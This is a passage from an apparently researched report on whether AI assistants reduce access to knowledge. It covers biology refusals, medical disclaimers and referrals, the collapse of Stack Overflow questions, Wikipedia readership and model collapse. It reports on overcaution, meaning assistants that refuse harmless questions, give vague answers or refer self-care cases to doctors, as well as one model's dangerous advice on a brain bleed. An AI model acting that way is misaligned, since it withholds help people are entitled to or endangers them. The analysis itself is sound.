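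Nobody has yet checked what those answers left out. They could contain a full protocol with a disclaimer, which would be bad for safety, or a few harmless generalities, which would be of little use to the researcher. Only about a third of these nine models' partial answers to dual-use prompts included a safety reason. In the rest, the model may have lacked the knowledge to answer fully.

### Who can get the answer elsewhere

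When one assistant refuses an ordinary biology question, a second will nearly always answer it, because most models answer almost every harmless question. But none of these studies measured how many people try a second assistant. People may give up if they think that all assistants follow the same rules, or that the refusal means the question was improper.

Being able to choose between models helps experts most. Quick knew that the question was harmless, knew where to find other models and could tell a good answer from a bad one. A beginner who switches from a strict assistant to a weaker one may get a wrong answer and not notice. People whose school or employer provides only one assistant may have no easy alternative. A refusal can also stop an automated research project halfway through, with nobody there to send the step to another model.

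People who want to do harm have the same choice. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave substantive answers to 379 of the 398 BioTIER prompts that models should refuse, and six models together gave them to 388. Marshall and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were accurate, and a weaker model may not provide the expert help that Anthropic fears from its best ones. But when knowledge is available from many models, one company's strict filter mainly stops people who don't look elsewhere.

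Marshall and colleagues therefore want developers to agree on a minimum standard. If it covered only their most dangerous set of questions, the public would lose very little. If every developer copied the way Opus 4.7 handled protein design, trying a second assistant would rarely help with that work. People could still run the open-weight models they had already downloaded, but those would gradually go out of date, and developers may train later ones without the hazardous material.

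## Medical questions: disclaimers, caution and useful answers

Nearly everyone has medical questions, while few people will ever need help designing a protein. Apart from Fable 5 with its launch filter, assistants seem to rarely refuse medical questions, so hedging is a more likely problem than refusal.

Gottfried and colleagues report that in February 2026, 20% of US adults, or 42% of those who use chatbots, said they use chatbots for medical advice. Other polls give higher figures. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which a quarter of US adults use AI tools for health advice. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites another in which 32% had used a general-purpose assistant for health information or advice in the past year. The wording probably explains part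 of the gap, because someone who asks what a blood test measures may not think of the reply as medical advice. Worldwide, more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*.

### A disclaimer, a referral and a vague answer

Paracetamol, which Americans call acetaminophen, is a common painkiller that damages the liver in overdose. British leaflets for the usual 500 mg tablets tell adults to take no more than eight in 24 hours. An assistant can be cautious about this drug in three ways, with very different effects on the person asking:

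- **Disclaimer.** The assistant gives the limit of eight tablets and adds that it is an AI and not a doctor. The reader loses a second or two.
- **Referral.** Someone writes that they have taken twelve tablets since this morning and feel fine. The right answer is to get medical help immediately, because liver damage can take days to show. Here the referral is the useful information.
- **Vagueness.** The assistant replies that the right dose depends on the person, and that they should follow the label or ask a pharmacist. Someone who has thrown away the box now knows less than the leaflet would have told them.

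Caution takes knowledge away when it makes an answer vague. A referral can do so too, if the assistant sends someone to a doctor instead of answering a question they could have dealt with at home. But a long answer isn't necessarily vague. An answer about paracetamol, for example, can mention that many cold remedies also contain it and that people with liver disease or a low body weight may need a lower maximum dose. These details make the answer both more cautious and more useful.

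### The fall in disclaimers

The best-known study of medical caution, *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025), counted only disclaimers. Between February and April 2025, the researchers asked each of 17 language models the same 500 medical questions three times. The questions came from common web searches and symptom checkers, with 100 in each of five categories: symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medicines, mental health, and test results.

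An answer counted as having a disclaimer only if it included an explicit statement such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". Telling the user to see a doctor didn't count.

| Models released in | Number of models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

The decline looks steadier than it was. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for almost all of the 2024 figure, because it put disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers while the other eight models averaged a little over 1%. Most developers' models had therefore almost stopped giving disclaimers by 2024. The years are when the models were released. All the testing took place in 2025, and the older models may have behaved differently when they were new.

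Even GPT-3.5 Turbo used disclaimers unevenly. They appeared in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medicines.

Sharma and colleagues also showed models 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, and asked what each image meant. They report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% for models released in 2023 to 1.05% for those released in 2025. The 1.05% figure seems to be wrong, because Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models from 2025, gave disclaimers for 68.8% of the X-rays and about 26% of the other images. Averaging the four models' published rates gives about 10%, which is still a fall from 2023, but a much smaller one.

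### Most answers still recommend a doctor

Models that stopped adding disclaimers still told people to see a doctor. For *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) put 227 real questions from online medical consultation sites to four models in July 2025. They rated each answer on a five-step scale, from no caution, through a general disclaimer, to urgent advice to get medical help. Of the 908 answers, 97% recommended a professional in some form.

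Both studies tested GPT-4o. In the first, its disclaimer rate can't have been much above 1%, judging by the average for its year. In the second, 88% of its answers told the user unconditionally to see a professional, urgently or otherwise. Readers might think GPT-4o had become reckless or was extremely cautious, depending on which study they read.

The referrals were at least partly sensible, since all four models gave stronger ones when the symptoms were more urgent. But a doctor and a psychologist had judged 77 of the questions suitable for self-care or a delayed check-up, and three of the models usually recommended seeing a professional for those too. This could be a burden for someone who has no regular doctor or has to pay for each visit. However, Reis and colleagues recorded only the strongest caution in each answer, so one that explained a rash fully and ended with "see your GP" scored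 the same as "see your GP" alone. They also used GPT-4o for most of the scoring, and for some models its scores agreed only moderately with those of two doctors.

It's unclear whether disclaimer rates have kept falling. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of questions about back pain published in August 2026, found disclaimers in 82.8% of text answers but only 28% of answers to questions that included images. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave disclaimers in all of their text answers and none of their answers to questions with images. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, published in June 2026, found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about the hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy, although Sharma and colleagues had found almost none when later versions of GPT-4o answered questions about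 chest X-rays.

Changes in the models can't explain all this, since GPT-4o was at both extremes. One likely reason is that the researchers counted different things. The hip study's example of a disclaimer includes an instruction to have the child's medical team review the X-ray, which Sharma and colleagues would have counted as a referral rather than a disclaimer. The questions also differed, and a model may give more warnings when asked about a sick child. Sharma and colleagues tested the models through the API, and they point out that the same model might behave differently in an app. Nobody seems to have repeated their test on models released in 2026, so the trend after early 2025 is unknown.

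### What OpenAI's policy changed

In autumn 2025, some people believed that OpenAI had banned ChatGPT from giving medical advice. Headlines such as CTV News' *OpenAI updates policies so ChatGPT won't provide medical or legal advice* contributed to this belief, though the article included OpenAI's denial.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect on 29 October, bars people from using the company's services to provide "tailored advice that requires a license", such as medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Like OpenAI's other usage rules, this one applies to users rather than to the model.

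The rule wasn't entirely new either. OpenAI told CTV News that "this is not a new change to our terms" and that ChatGPT would still help people understand health information. According to the policy's changelog, the October update combined the rules for different products, which probably made an existing restriction more visible to ordinary ChatGPT users. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such clauses as a way for AI companies to shift liability to their users. That seems a better explanation for the rule than a plan to withhold answers.

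Under the 2025 wording, a patient who asked about their own rash might still have wondered whether that broke the rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, largely removes this doubt. The restriction now covers "building or offering AI tools that provide others with" tailored advice of this kind. A company that sells a symptom checker built on OpenAI's models must involve a licensed professional, but the rule does not cover a person who asks about their own medication. OpenAI also forbids anyone to imply that the AI holds professional credentials.

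OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) calls the changes to its rules on high-stakes uses a clarification. The company launched a health product between the two versions, so it probably didn't want ChatGPT to stop discussing people's health.

### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Users can connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health and MyFitnessPal, so that answers are based partly on their own data. The product can explain recent test results, help prepare for an appointment, advise on diet and exercise, and compare insurance options. OpenAI says it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

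Despite that phrase, ChatGPT Health answers some questions about what might be wrong. Suppose a user's blood test shows low ferritin, a protein that stores iron. Explaining the result means telling the user that they are probably short of iron, which is close to a diagnosis. The product also takes questions about serious symptoms and suggests how urgently to see a clinician (triage), according to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Underestimating the urgency is the worse error because the patient may miss life-saving treatment, whereas overestimating it mainly leads to unnecessary visits.

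This gives the developer a good reason to err on the side of referral. But how often assistants get triage wrong is disputed. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that some of the apparent failures result from how researchers set up the triage tests.

### Whether people can use the answers

People can fail to get an answer from an assistant even when it has the relevant knowledge and does not refuse to share it. The clearest evidence comes from a randomised Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, in which Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios to handle as if they had happened at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, and four others listed the relevant conditions.

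Participants chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. They were randomly assigned to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use whatever they normally would. Most of the control group used web search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models.

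| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of a little under half. The groups chose the right level of care about equally often, 43% of the time overall, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

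Much of the models' knowledge didn't reach participants, for two reasons. First, the models often didn't get the facts they needed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and only seven of those 16 participants mentioned further symptoms later. Second, many participants didn't pick out the right suggestion when they got one. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants' final lists were hardly more accurate.

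The models also made mistakes. Two participants described very similar symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Participants were acting out an illness, and people with a real headache might describe it more fully and care more about the reply. The models were also out of date by the time the study appeared. But better medical knowledge alone wouldn't have fixed the problem, because these models could already identify nearly all the conditions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) similarly argues that the usual tests start from a well-described case and skip the stage at which a worried person works out what to mention.

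A more recent trial suggests that an assistant can help with that stage by asking questions. Between November 2025 and May 2026, Tan and colleagues at Google randomly assigned users of the Google Health app to different versions of a chatbot before a doctor's appointment. All versions ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One only answered health questions and was instructed not to diagnose or recommend treatment. The others first gathered the person's symptoms and history, then explained what to expect and built a list of questions for the doctor.

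The analysis covers 802 people. Of those who used a structured version, 73.8% felt prepared for the visit, compared with 57.0% of those who used the plain chatbot, and 81.4% felt confident about what to ask, compared with 67.1%. Doctors who didn't know which version they were reading judged the structured conversations more comprehensive and rated all versions highly for safety.

Everyone in this trial used AI, so the trial can't show whether a chatbot prepares people better than a web search or a printed list of questions. Many people also dropped out or skipped the survey, which measured how prepared people felt rather than how prepared they were. Patients' ratings had no significant correlation with doctors' ratings of the same conversations. Still, the model was the same in every group, so the gains must have come from how it guided the conversation.

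Bean and colleagues' result suggests that people who give up web search for a chatbot may lose some practical access to medical knowledge, even if the chatbot never refuses a question or adds a disclaimer. The trial at Google suggests that developers could restore some of that access through design, at least for people who already have an appointment.

### Fewer warnings and misplaced trust

Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to carry a disclaimer because they worry that people will mistake fluent text for clinician-approved advice. The Oxford study provides some support for this concern. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

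It is less certain that a disclaimer would have helped. In an experiment with 500 people, Zhou and colleagues compared a generic notice with four fuller warnings about the risks of AI, some specific to health and some explaining why language models make mistakes. Everyone then watched the same prepared conversations about problems such as diabetes and loneliness.

The fuller warnings reduced trust by 0.45 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant to about the 33rd percentile of the group that saw only the generic notice. Warnings about health reduced trust most. On average, the fuller warnings didn't make people more confident about when to rely on an assistant, although confidence rose among participants who knew more about AI and fell among those who enjoy analytical thinking less.

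Among people who didn't see the fuller warnings, those with the least understanding of language models trusted them most. That's a good argument for warning those people properly. We can't learn much from the experiment about one-line disclaimers, though, because every group saw some kind of notice. It also measured people's attitudes rather than what they did when they were ill.

A disclaimer would be more useful if it appeared mainly on unreliable answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested this with ten fictional eye emergencies and found almost no correlation between how often DeepSeek R1's answers carried a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful. A patient couldn't have used the disclaimer to tell a dangerous answer from a safe one. Putting the same notice on every answer, as Sharma and colleagues propose,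 wouldn't help with this either, though they also want the wording to reflect how serious the case is. Referrals that get stronger with the urgency of the symptoms already convey some of that seriousness.

There is little direct evidence that patients have been harmed. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review published in October 2026, discusses an experiment in which both experts and laypeople judged only 31% of ChatGPT's 94 answers to incomplete self-diagnosis questions correct. According to the review, nobody measured actual misdiagnosis or delayed treatment. Zhou and colleagues mention a far more serious harm, suicides that people have linked to chatbots, but a link doesn't establish that the chatbot was the cause. Their own experiment also suggests that warnings are weakest in this area, since people still preferred an assistant to web search for emotional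 companionship, whichever warning they had seen.

The loss of disclaimers has probably done little damage by itself, but the wrong advice they were meant to guard against is a real danger. Someone with a brain haemorrhage who reads "lie down in a dark room" needs to be directed to emergency care far more than they need a reminder that the advice came from an AI.

### Is medical hedging growing?

AI assistants probably haven't become more cautious in answering medical questions, as far as anyone has measured. Explicit disclaimers became much rarer in models released up to early 2025. Newer studies have found many disclaimers in some settings, but their definitions differ too much to show a rise. Referrals to medical professionals were nearly universal in mid-2025, but without a comparable earlier count, we can't tell whether they were becoming more or less common.

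Vagueness matters most for access, but researchers have studied it least. The closest evidence is about omissions, from a comparison of six chatbots on chronic cough questions described in the same October review. The chatbots averaged about 80% accuracy but left out significant clinical information in every case. Those omissions might come from caution, for example if developers trained a model to give partial answers, but they might equally come from gaps in the model's knowledge or from keeping answers short.

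A fairly simple test could separate vagueness from the other two kinds of caution. Researchers could take a few hundred facts from patient leaflets, such as the eight-tablet limit, ask each new model about them in ordinary language, and check whether the replies include them. Until somebody does this every year, there is no good evidence on whether assistants are withholding more or less of the information in these leaflets over time.

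## Stack Overflow and Wikipedia since ChatGPT

When an assistant leaves something out of an answer, the user can still look it up in a public source, as long as people keep writing and updating those sources. The third claim behind the worry is that these sources are shrinking. Stack Overflow and Wikipedia are good tests of this claim. Both are knowledge commons, meaning that many volunteers write and maintain them and anyone can read them for free.

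Two well-known programming bloggers, Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky, built Stack Overflow as a free alternative to Experts Exchange. Before 2008, programmers who searched Google often landed on Experts Exchange, where they could read the question but had to pay about $20 a month for the answers, according to *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, a blog post by a former contributor. On Stack Overflow, anyone could ask a question, other users voted the best answers to the top, and the page stayed up for the next person with the same problem.

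### From 207,000 questions a month to fewer than 1,000

Stack Overflow belongs to a network of sites called Stack Exchange, which lets anyone query its database with a public tool, the Data Explorer. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives these counts from late October:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
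| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| August 2026 | 1,019 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The number of questions on Stack Overflow fell by 47% in the eight and a half years before ChatGPT and by 99% in the four years after it. The annual decline grew from 41% in 2023 to 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025, according to the yearly totals in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

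### Why the counts for December 2025 disagree

Techzine's *What does the drought at Stack Overflow teach us?* gives 3,862 questions for December 2025, while Oh, in *Stack Overflow's forum is dead thanks to AI*, gives 6,866. The figures differ mainly because of deleted questions, which the Data Explorer includes in one table of posts and leaves out of another. jpluimers (2026) points out in *Stack Overflow's forum is dead thanks to AI* that Oh's chart is labelled as including deleted questions. Techzine's figure fits the table without them, because it is 78% below the Data Explorer's count of surviving questions from a year earlier.

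If the two counts date from about the same time, moderators or askers had removed about 44% of December's questions within weeks. The larger count is the better measure of how many people still try the site, and the smaller one of how many questions remain for others to read.

The smaller number also depends on when someone runs the query. For the same month, Futurism's *Stack Underflow* reported 3,607 questions, PPC Land's count in August was 3,314, and Cornelißen's count in October was 4,166. Deletions could explain the drop between the first two counts, but not the later increase. Perhaps the site restored some questions. Whichever count is right, the site lost more than three quarters of its monthly questions in a year. The fall since 2014 is probably steeper than the table shows, because the older months have had longer to lose questions.

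### A comparison with Russian, Chinese and mathematics forums

The timing alone doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused the fall. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) estimated ChatGPT's effect by comparing Stack Overflow with four similar sites that it should have affected less. The Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault are programming forums for users in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable. Mathematics Stack Exchange and MathOverflow cover university and research mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT was bad at in early 2023.

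Their method, difference-in-differences, has three steps:

1. Count the questions and answers posted on each site every week, for 48 weeks before ChatGPT's release and 25 weeks after it.
2. Use the change at the comparison sites to estimate how many posts Stack Overflow would have had without ChatGPT.
3. Treat the gap between that estimate and the real number as ChatGPT's effect.

For example, suppose Stack Overflow starts with 60,000 posts a week, and the comparison sites then lose 10% of theirs. Without ChatGPT, Stack Overflow should have about 54,000. If it has 40,500, the effect would be a 25% drop from 54,000, even though its posts fell 32.5% in total.

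In the real data, the gap averaged 15% over the six months. It grew as more people started using ChatGPT, and levelled off at around 25% by the end of April 2023. For questions alone, the average was 10%, but that estimate is less certain.

The method assumes that Stack Overflow and the other sites would have followed parallel trends if ChatGPT hadn't appeared. Nobody can check this directly, but the sites had moved in similar ways during the months before the release. The result held when del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used data starting in 2019, allowed each site its own long-term trend, or left out the Russian and Chinese sites.

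Another event that affected only Stack Overflow that winter could still have skewed the results. The best-known candidate is a strike by the site's moderators, but it began in June 2023, after the period the data cover.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call 25% a lower bound because ChatGPT probably reduced posting on the comparison sites too. Some people in Russia and China used it through VPNs, which hide a user's location, and some mathematics students presumably tried it. If so, the estimate of how many posts Stack Overflow would have had without ChatGPT is too low, and so is the 25%. They ended the comparison in May 2023 because later models were better at mathematics and some were available in Russia and China. The 25% therefore covers only the first six months after ChatGPT's release, and there is no similar estimate for the much larger fall since then.

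A comparison of programming languages also suggests that ChatGPT was responsible. Posts about Python and JavaScript fell more than posts about less common languages. The more projects a language had on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the larger the drop tended to be (a correlation of −0.45). ChatGPT was trained on more code in popular languages, so it could answer questions about them better. Dislike of the moderators alone would not easily explain why posts about popular languages fell more.

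### Which posts and which people disappeared

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also checked whether the missing posts were mostly bad ones, using the votes each post had received five weeks after it appeared. Neither the share of questions with negative scores nor the mix of good and bad answers changed. Duplicates can't explain much of the fall, since an earlier estimate put them at only 3% of posts. Votes are a rough measure, though, because fewer people were around to vote and a useful answer about an obscure tool may never get many.

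They also grouped posts by how often the writer had posted before:

| Earlier posts by the writer | Estimated average fall in posts |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| 1–10 | 22% |
| 11–100 | 22% |
| More than 100 | 15% |

More experienced users cut back on answers more than on questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that answering had become less rewarding because fewer people saw the answers. If so, ChatGPT could reduce answers even from people who never used it.

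Other studies disagree about who left. Burtch and colleagues, whose work del Rio-Chanona and colleagues discuss, found a sharp drop in posts by new users. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months and found that those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). Du and colleagues found nearly the opposite in seven Stack Exchange communities. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) reports that the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by close to half on the sites where AI answers best, while committed regulars barely changed.

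These studies measure different things, which may explain some of the conflict. Du and colleagues looked at whether people stayed, which a count of first posts doesn't show. If experts leave the forum, questions go unanswered now. Losing newcomers would also leave fewer experts later, because many of the people who answer questions started by asking a basic one.

### The decline before ChatGPT

Stack Overflow's problems began long before 2022. According to the former contributor's blog post, the sustained decline began in March 2018, when there were 14.2% fewer questions than a year earlier. From 2014, moderators had been closing duplicate and low-quality questions faster. This kept the archive tidy, but newcomers could have a question closed within minutes and get a link to an eight-year-old thread that didn't quite fit their problem. In April 2018 Jay Hanlon, a vice-president of the company,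 admitted that too many people experienced the site as "a hostile or elitist place". PPC Land mentions a study of 968 posts by new users, which found that 49% met obstacles such as closure, a lack of replies or unexplained negative scores.

Some of the decline may have been harmless. jpluimers suggests that much of the discussion had moved to GitHub, and that people had already asked many of the fundamental questions on each topic. A programmer who finds a good answer from 2013 has no reason to ask again. But The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* (2025) also describes developers taking their questions, from about 2020, to the chat services Discord and Telegram, which are harder to search.

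However, the earlier decline was far too slow to explain what came next. Yearly questions fell by 28% between 2020 and 2022, or about 15% a year. At that rate from November 2022, the site would still have received roughly 58,000 questions in September 2026, but it received 969. This projection is rough, since people can stop asking questions on a shrinking forum once nobody is left to answer. But something must have pushed the site to that point so quickly, and assistants are by far the most obvious cause.

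The effects of AI are also hard to separate from those of the site's management. The moderators went on strike in 2023 because the company had reversed a ban on AI-generated posts without consulting them. *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) describes how 125 moderators signed a letter saying they would stop closing posts and handling complaints. After the company agreed in 2024 to supply its content to OpenAI, some contributors deleted their old answers or replaced them with gibberish. Other users strongly supported a comment that read "We are literally curating Google's data set for free".

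Scholtz and colleagues don't claim that these disputes caused people to leave. They mostly studied comments by established users on four unpopular announcements, so their sample was likely to be angry. The blog post also summarises Wu, Ajmani and colleagues' study of the strike, which drew on 2,070 messages and 14 interviews. They concluded that the company had been losing its volunteers' loyalty for years and that the AI policy was the last straw. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, treats the strike as one reason not to attribute the whole fall after 2022 to AI, which seems right. Still, AI may have driven people away first by answering their questions and then by making volunteers feel exploited.

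### A larger share of new questions

Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, said in December 2025 that nearly all of the early decline was in very simple questions, and that people still bring complex ones to the site "because there's no other place". If that were true, the public would have lost little, since assistants can answer the simple questions.

A working paper by Neha Sharma of the Wharton School and Simin Li of Tulane University offers some support for this. They studied about 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023. Each question has tags, such as the name of a programming language or database, and they counted a question as novel if its tags had never appeared together before. Within four months of ChatGPT's release, the share of novel questions had risen by 8.6 percentage points, according to Knowledge at Wharton. After seven months it was 40.9%,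 the highest since at least 2020.

The share of novel questions on a forum can rise just because people ask fewer routine ones. If a forum gets 40 novel questions and 60 routine ones, and 40 of the routine ones move to ChatGPT, the novel share rises from 40% to 67% even though the number of novel questions stays the same. Sharma and Li found that questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, or about 10,669 a month, while novel questions rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month, so both changes raised the novel share.

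Those figures imply that there were about 43,000 novel questions and 80,000 routine ones a month before the change. On that basis, the average novel share rose from about 35% to 39%, and nearly four fifths of that rise came from the decline in routine questions. The number of novel questions grew in 2023, but much less than the change in their share might suggest.

The number of novel questions can't have kept growing. Stack Overflow received 969 questions in September 2026, and even if all of them were novel, that would be about 2% of the monthly number of novel questions in early 2023. Chandrasekar's claim may have been true of the early decline, but it no longer describes the site. People with complex questions have evidently found another place to ask them or have stopped asking in public.

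Sharma and Li's measure is also approximate. A beginner's simple question can count as "novel" because it involves an unusual pair of tools, while an expert's very hard question may not if it has only one common tag. This may be why their result is compatible with the steady votes in the earlier study, since a routine question can still be well written, useful and popular.

### Electronics, chemistry and hobby forums

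Programming may be an extreme case. Models were trained on an enormous amount of code, and a programmer can often check an answer within seconds by running it. A hobbyist whose amplifier hums has to describe the circuit, take measurements and perhaps solder in a new part before finding out whether the advice was right. A chemistry student can't check an equation by running it. Both may have more reason than a programmer to ask a person for a second opinion.

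The evidence suggests that the effect varies by subject. The mathematics forums lost less than Stack Overflow while ChatGPT was bad at mathematics, and Du and colleagues found the largest loss of newcomers on the sites where AI answers best. But this protection may not last, because assistants can improve at a subject within a year. Models struggled with university mathematics in 2023, and their successors prove famous theorems.

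Forums where people also socialise may do better. In Techzine's article Peter Zaitsev, the founder of the software company Percona, contrasts Stack Overflow with Reddit, which has reported significant traffic growth. He thinks this may be because people go to Reddit to discuss their passions with other people, but are happy to get a technical fix from a "soul-less robot". If he's right, that's good news for radio amateurs and people who restore old synthesisers, whose forums are partly social clubs. But this is one executive's guess, and growing traffic doesn't show that people are writing more useful technical posts.

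A monthly count of questions on Stack Exchange's electronics and chemistry sites would be a much better test. It would take little work, because the public interface that the former contributor used to count Stack Overflow's questions lets users choose the site. Independent hobby forums would be harder to count, since each keeps its own records. Until someone compares these sites with Stack Overflow, it would be rash to assume that chemistry or electronics has lost close to 99% of its questions.

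### Are the readers leaving too?

Question counts don't measure how many people still read Stack Overflow. Roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers remain online, and most people who used the site never posted anything. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the company's reply to its critics, which says that 64% of respondents to the 2026 developer survey said they visited the site less often for simple questions. The company adds that developers report asking more advanced questions and using the site to check AI answers.

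The Stack Overflow survey (2026) had 30,903 responses. People who answer a survey from Stack Overflow are probably more attached to the site than most, so the real loss of readers may be larger than the survey suggests. The survey also doesn't show how many visits the site lost. But it is plausible that people use old threads to check an assistant's answers, which would be an example of using an assistant in addition to an older source.

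Wikipedia has lost readers too, though on a very different scale. PPC Land reports that human visits to Wikipedia fell by 8% over a year while total visits rose, because visits by automated programs that collect web pages grew by more than human visits fell.

An 8% fall in a year is far from a collapse, and assistants may not have caused all of it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that Google was already using Wikipedia to fill the information boxes on its results pages, which gave people less reason to visit Wikipedia. Researchers called this the "paradox of re-use" years before ChatGPT. Google partly made up for it by putting links in the boxes. AI summaries add to the problem, since people click on fewer links when a summary appears.

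The 8% fall is in readers, and the number of editors doesn't have to fall with it. When someone asks ChatGPT instead of Stack Overflow, the site immediately loses a question and the answers it would have attracted. But getting a date from ChatGPT instead of Wikipedia removes nothing from the article that day, and the people who maintain it may not notice.

If some of those readers would have become editors, Wikipedia would eventually have fewer editors too, though existing ones would carry on for years. If the readers who leave are typical, an 8% fall in readership would lead to about 8% fewer new editors. The drop would probably be smaller, because people who only want a quick fact seem less likely to start editing than people who read whole articles. There is clear evidence that writers have left Stack Overflow and some evidence that readers have. Wikipedia's traffic figure shows a modest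 loss of readers, but it doesn't measure whether editors are leaving as well.

### When the answer stays in a private chat

An optimist could object that programmers are still solving problems, but no longer in public. The reasoning that once filled Stack Overflow threads may now take place in chats with Claude or ChatGPT, and there may well be more of it. Chatterji and colleagues' figures imply that technical messages to ChatGPT roughly doubled in the year to mid-2025, while the number of questions on Stack Overflow was falling fast.

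This is probably an improvement for the person asking, but the solution stays in their chat history, where others who have the same problem later can't find it. Cornelißen points out that a Stack Overflow question was public, so someone who ran into the same error two years later could find the answer, the objections to it and perhaps a note that it no longer worked from version 3.

That matters little unless the next person's assistant has to work out the answer. Suppose 500 people run into the same bug in a new piece of software, and each spends 20 minutes solving it with an assistant, for a total of about 167 hours. If one person had spent two hours writing up the solution and the other 499 had each needed two minutes to find and read it, the total would have been about 19 hours. This saving shrinks as assistants get faster, and disappears if they can solve the bug in two minutes.

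A public thread also lets readers judge an answer by its date, votes, author and any objections. In a private chat, nobody else sees the answer, so an assistant can repeat a mistake to thousands of people without any of them learning that it failed for the others. Cornelißen sees a small version of this inside companies, where five colleagues may ask an assistant the same question and get five slightly different answers.

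Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that the companies that run AI assistants have exclusive access to what users type in private chats, and can use it to improve their models. So a solution that one user works out today could, in principle, help another user next year. But people would depend on that company's assistant to get it, with whatever limits the company sets, whereas anyone can read or copy a public thread.

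Some of this reasoning could become public again. Cornelißen advises programmers to ask questions about open-source software in the projects' public forums, where both people and models can find the answers. Stack Overflow has launched a trial version of Stack Overflow for Agents, where AI agents share solutions and check one another's. If it works, an agent that spends an hour on an obscure bug could publish the fix without its user writing anything. But the agents would need a reliable way to tell a real fix from one that only seems to work. On the old site, this was the job of the volunteers who have been leaving.

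For now, answers to older problems are much easier to find than answers to new ones. Someone whose assistant refuses or fails to answer a question about software from 2015 can probably still find a thread about it, with several answers and years of corrections, but a question about software released in 2026 may have no thread.

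## Training on AI-written text and a shrinking supply of human text

If nobody publishes the solution to a software problem, it will be missing from the text that developers collect to train the next model. Later models could therefore fail to learn new facts. They could also lose old ones, because a growing share of web text comes from earlier models, which may have left things out. Researchers use the term "model collapse" for this second problem, in which models lose rare content and variety as developers train each generation on the output of earlier ones.

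### How a rare fact disappears

A language model learns how likely different pieces of text are, then writes by sampling from what it has learned. Common facts come up often in its output and rare ones seldom do. Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 documents mentions that a certain old amplifier needs an unusual capacitor. A model learns this rate perfectly and writes 1,000 new documents, and the next model learns only from those. Each document has a 0.999 chance of leaving the fact out, so the chance that all of them do is:

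0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37

That probability is about 37%. If it happens, the second model's training data won't include the fact, and the third model can learn it only from outside data.

The fact might also appear two or three times by chance, which would make it more likely to survive the next generation. But it can still be lost in any later generation. The chance that it has vanished is about 53% after two generations and 84% after ten. A fact found in 1 of every 100 documents has only about a 0.004% chance of being absent from the first sample, so rare facts tend to disappear first.

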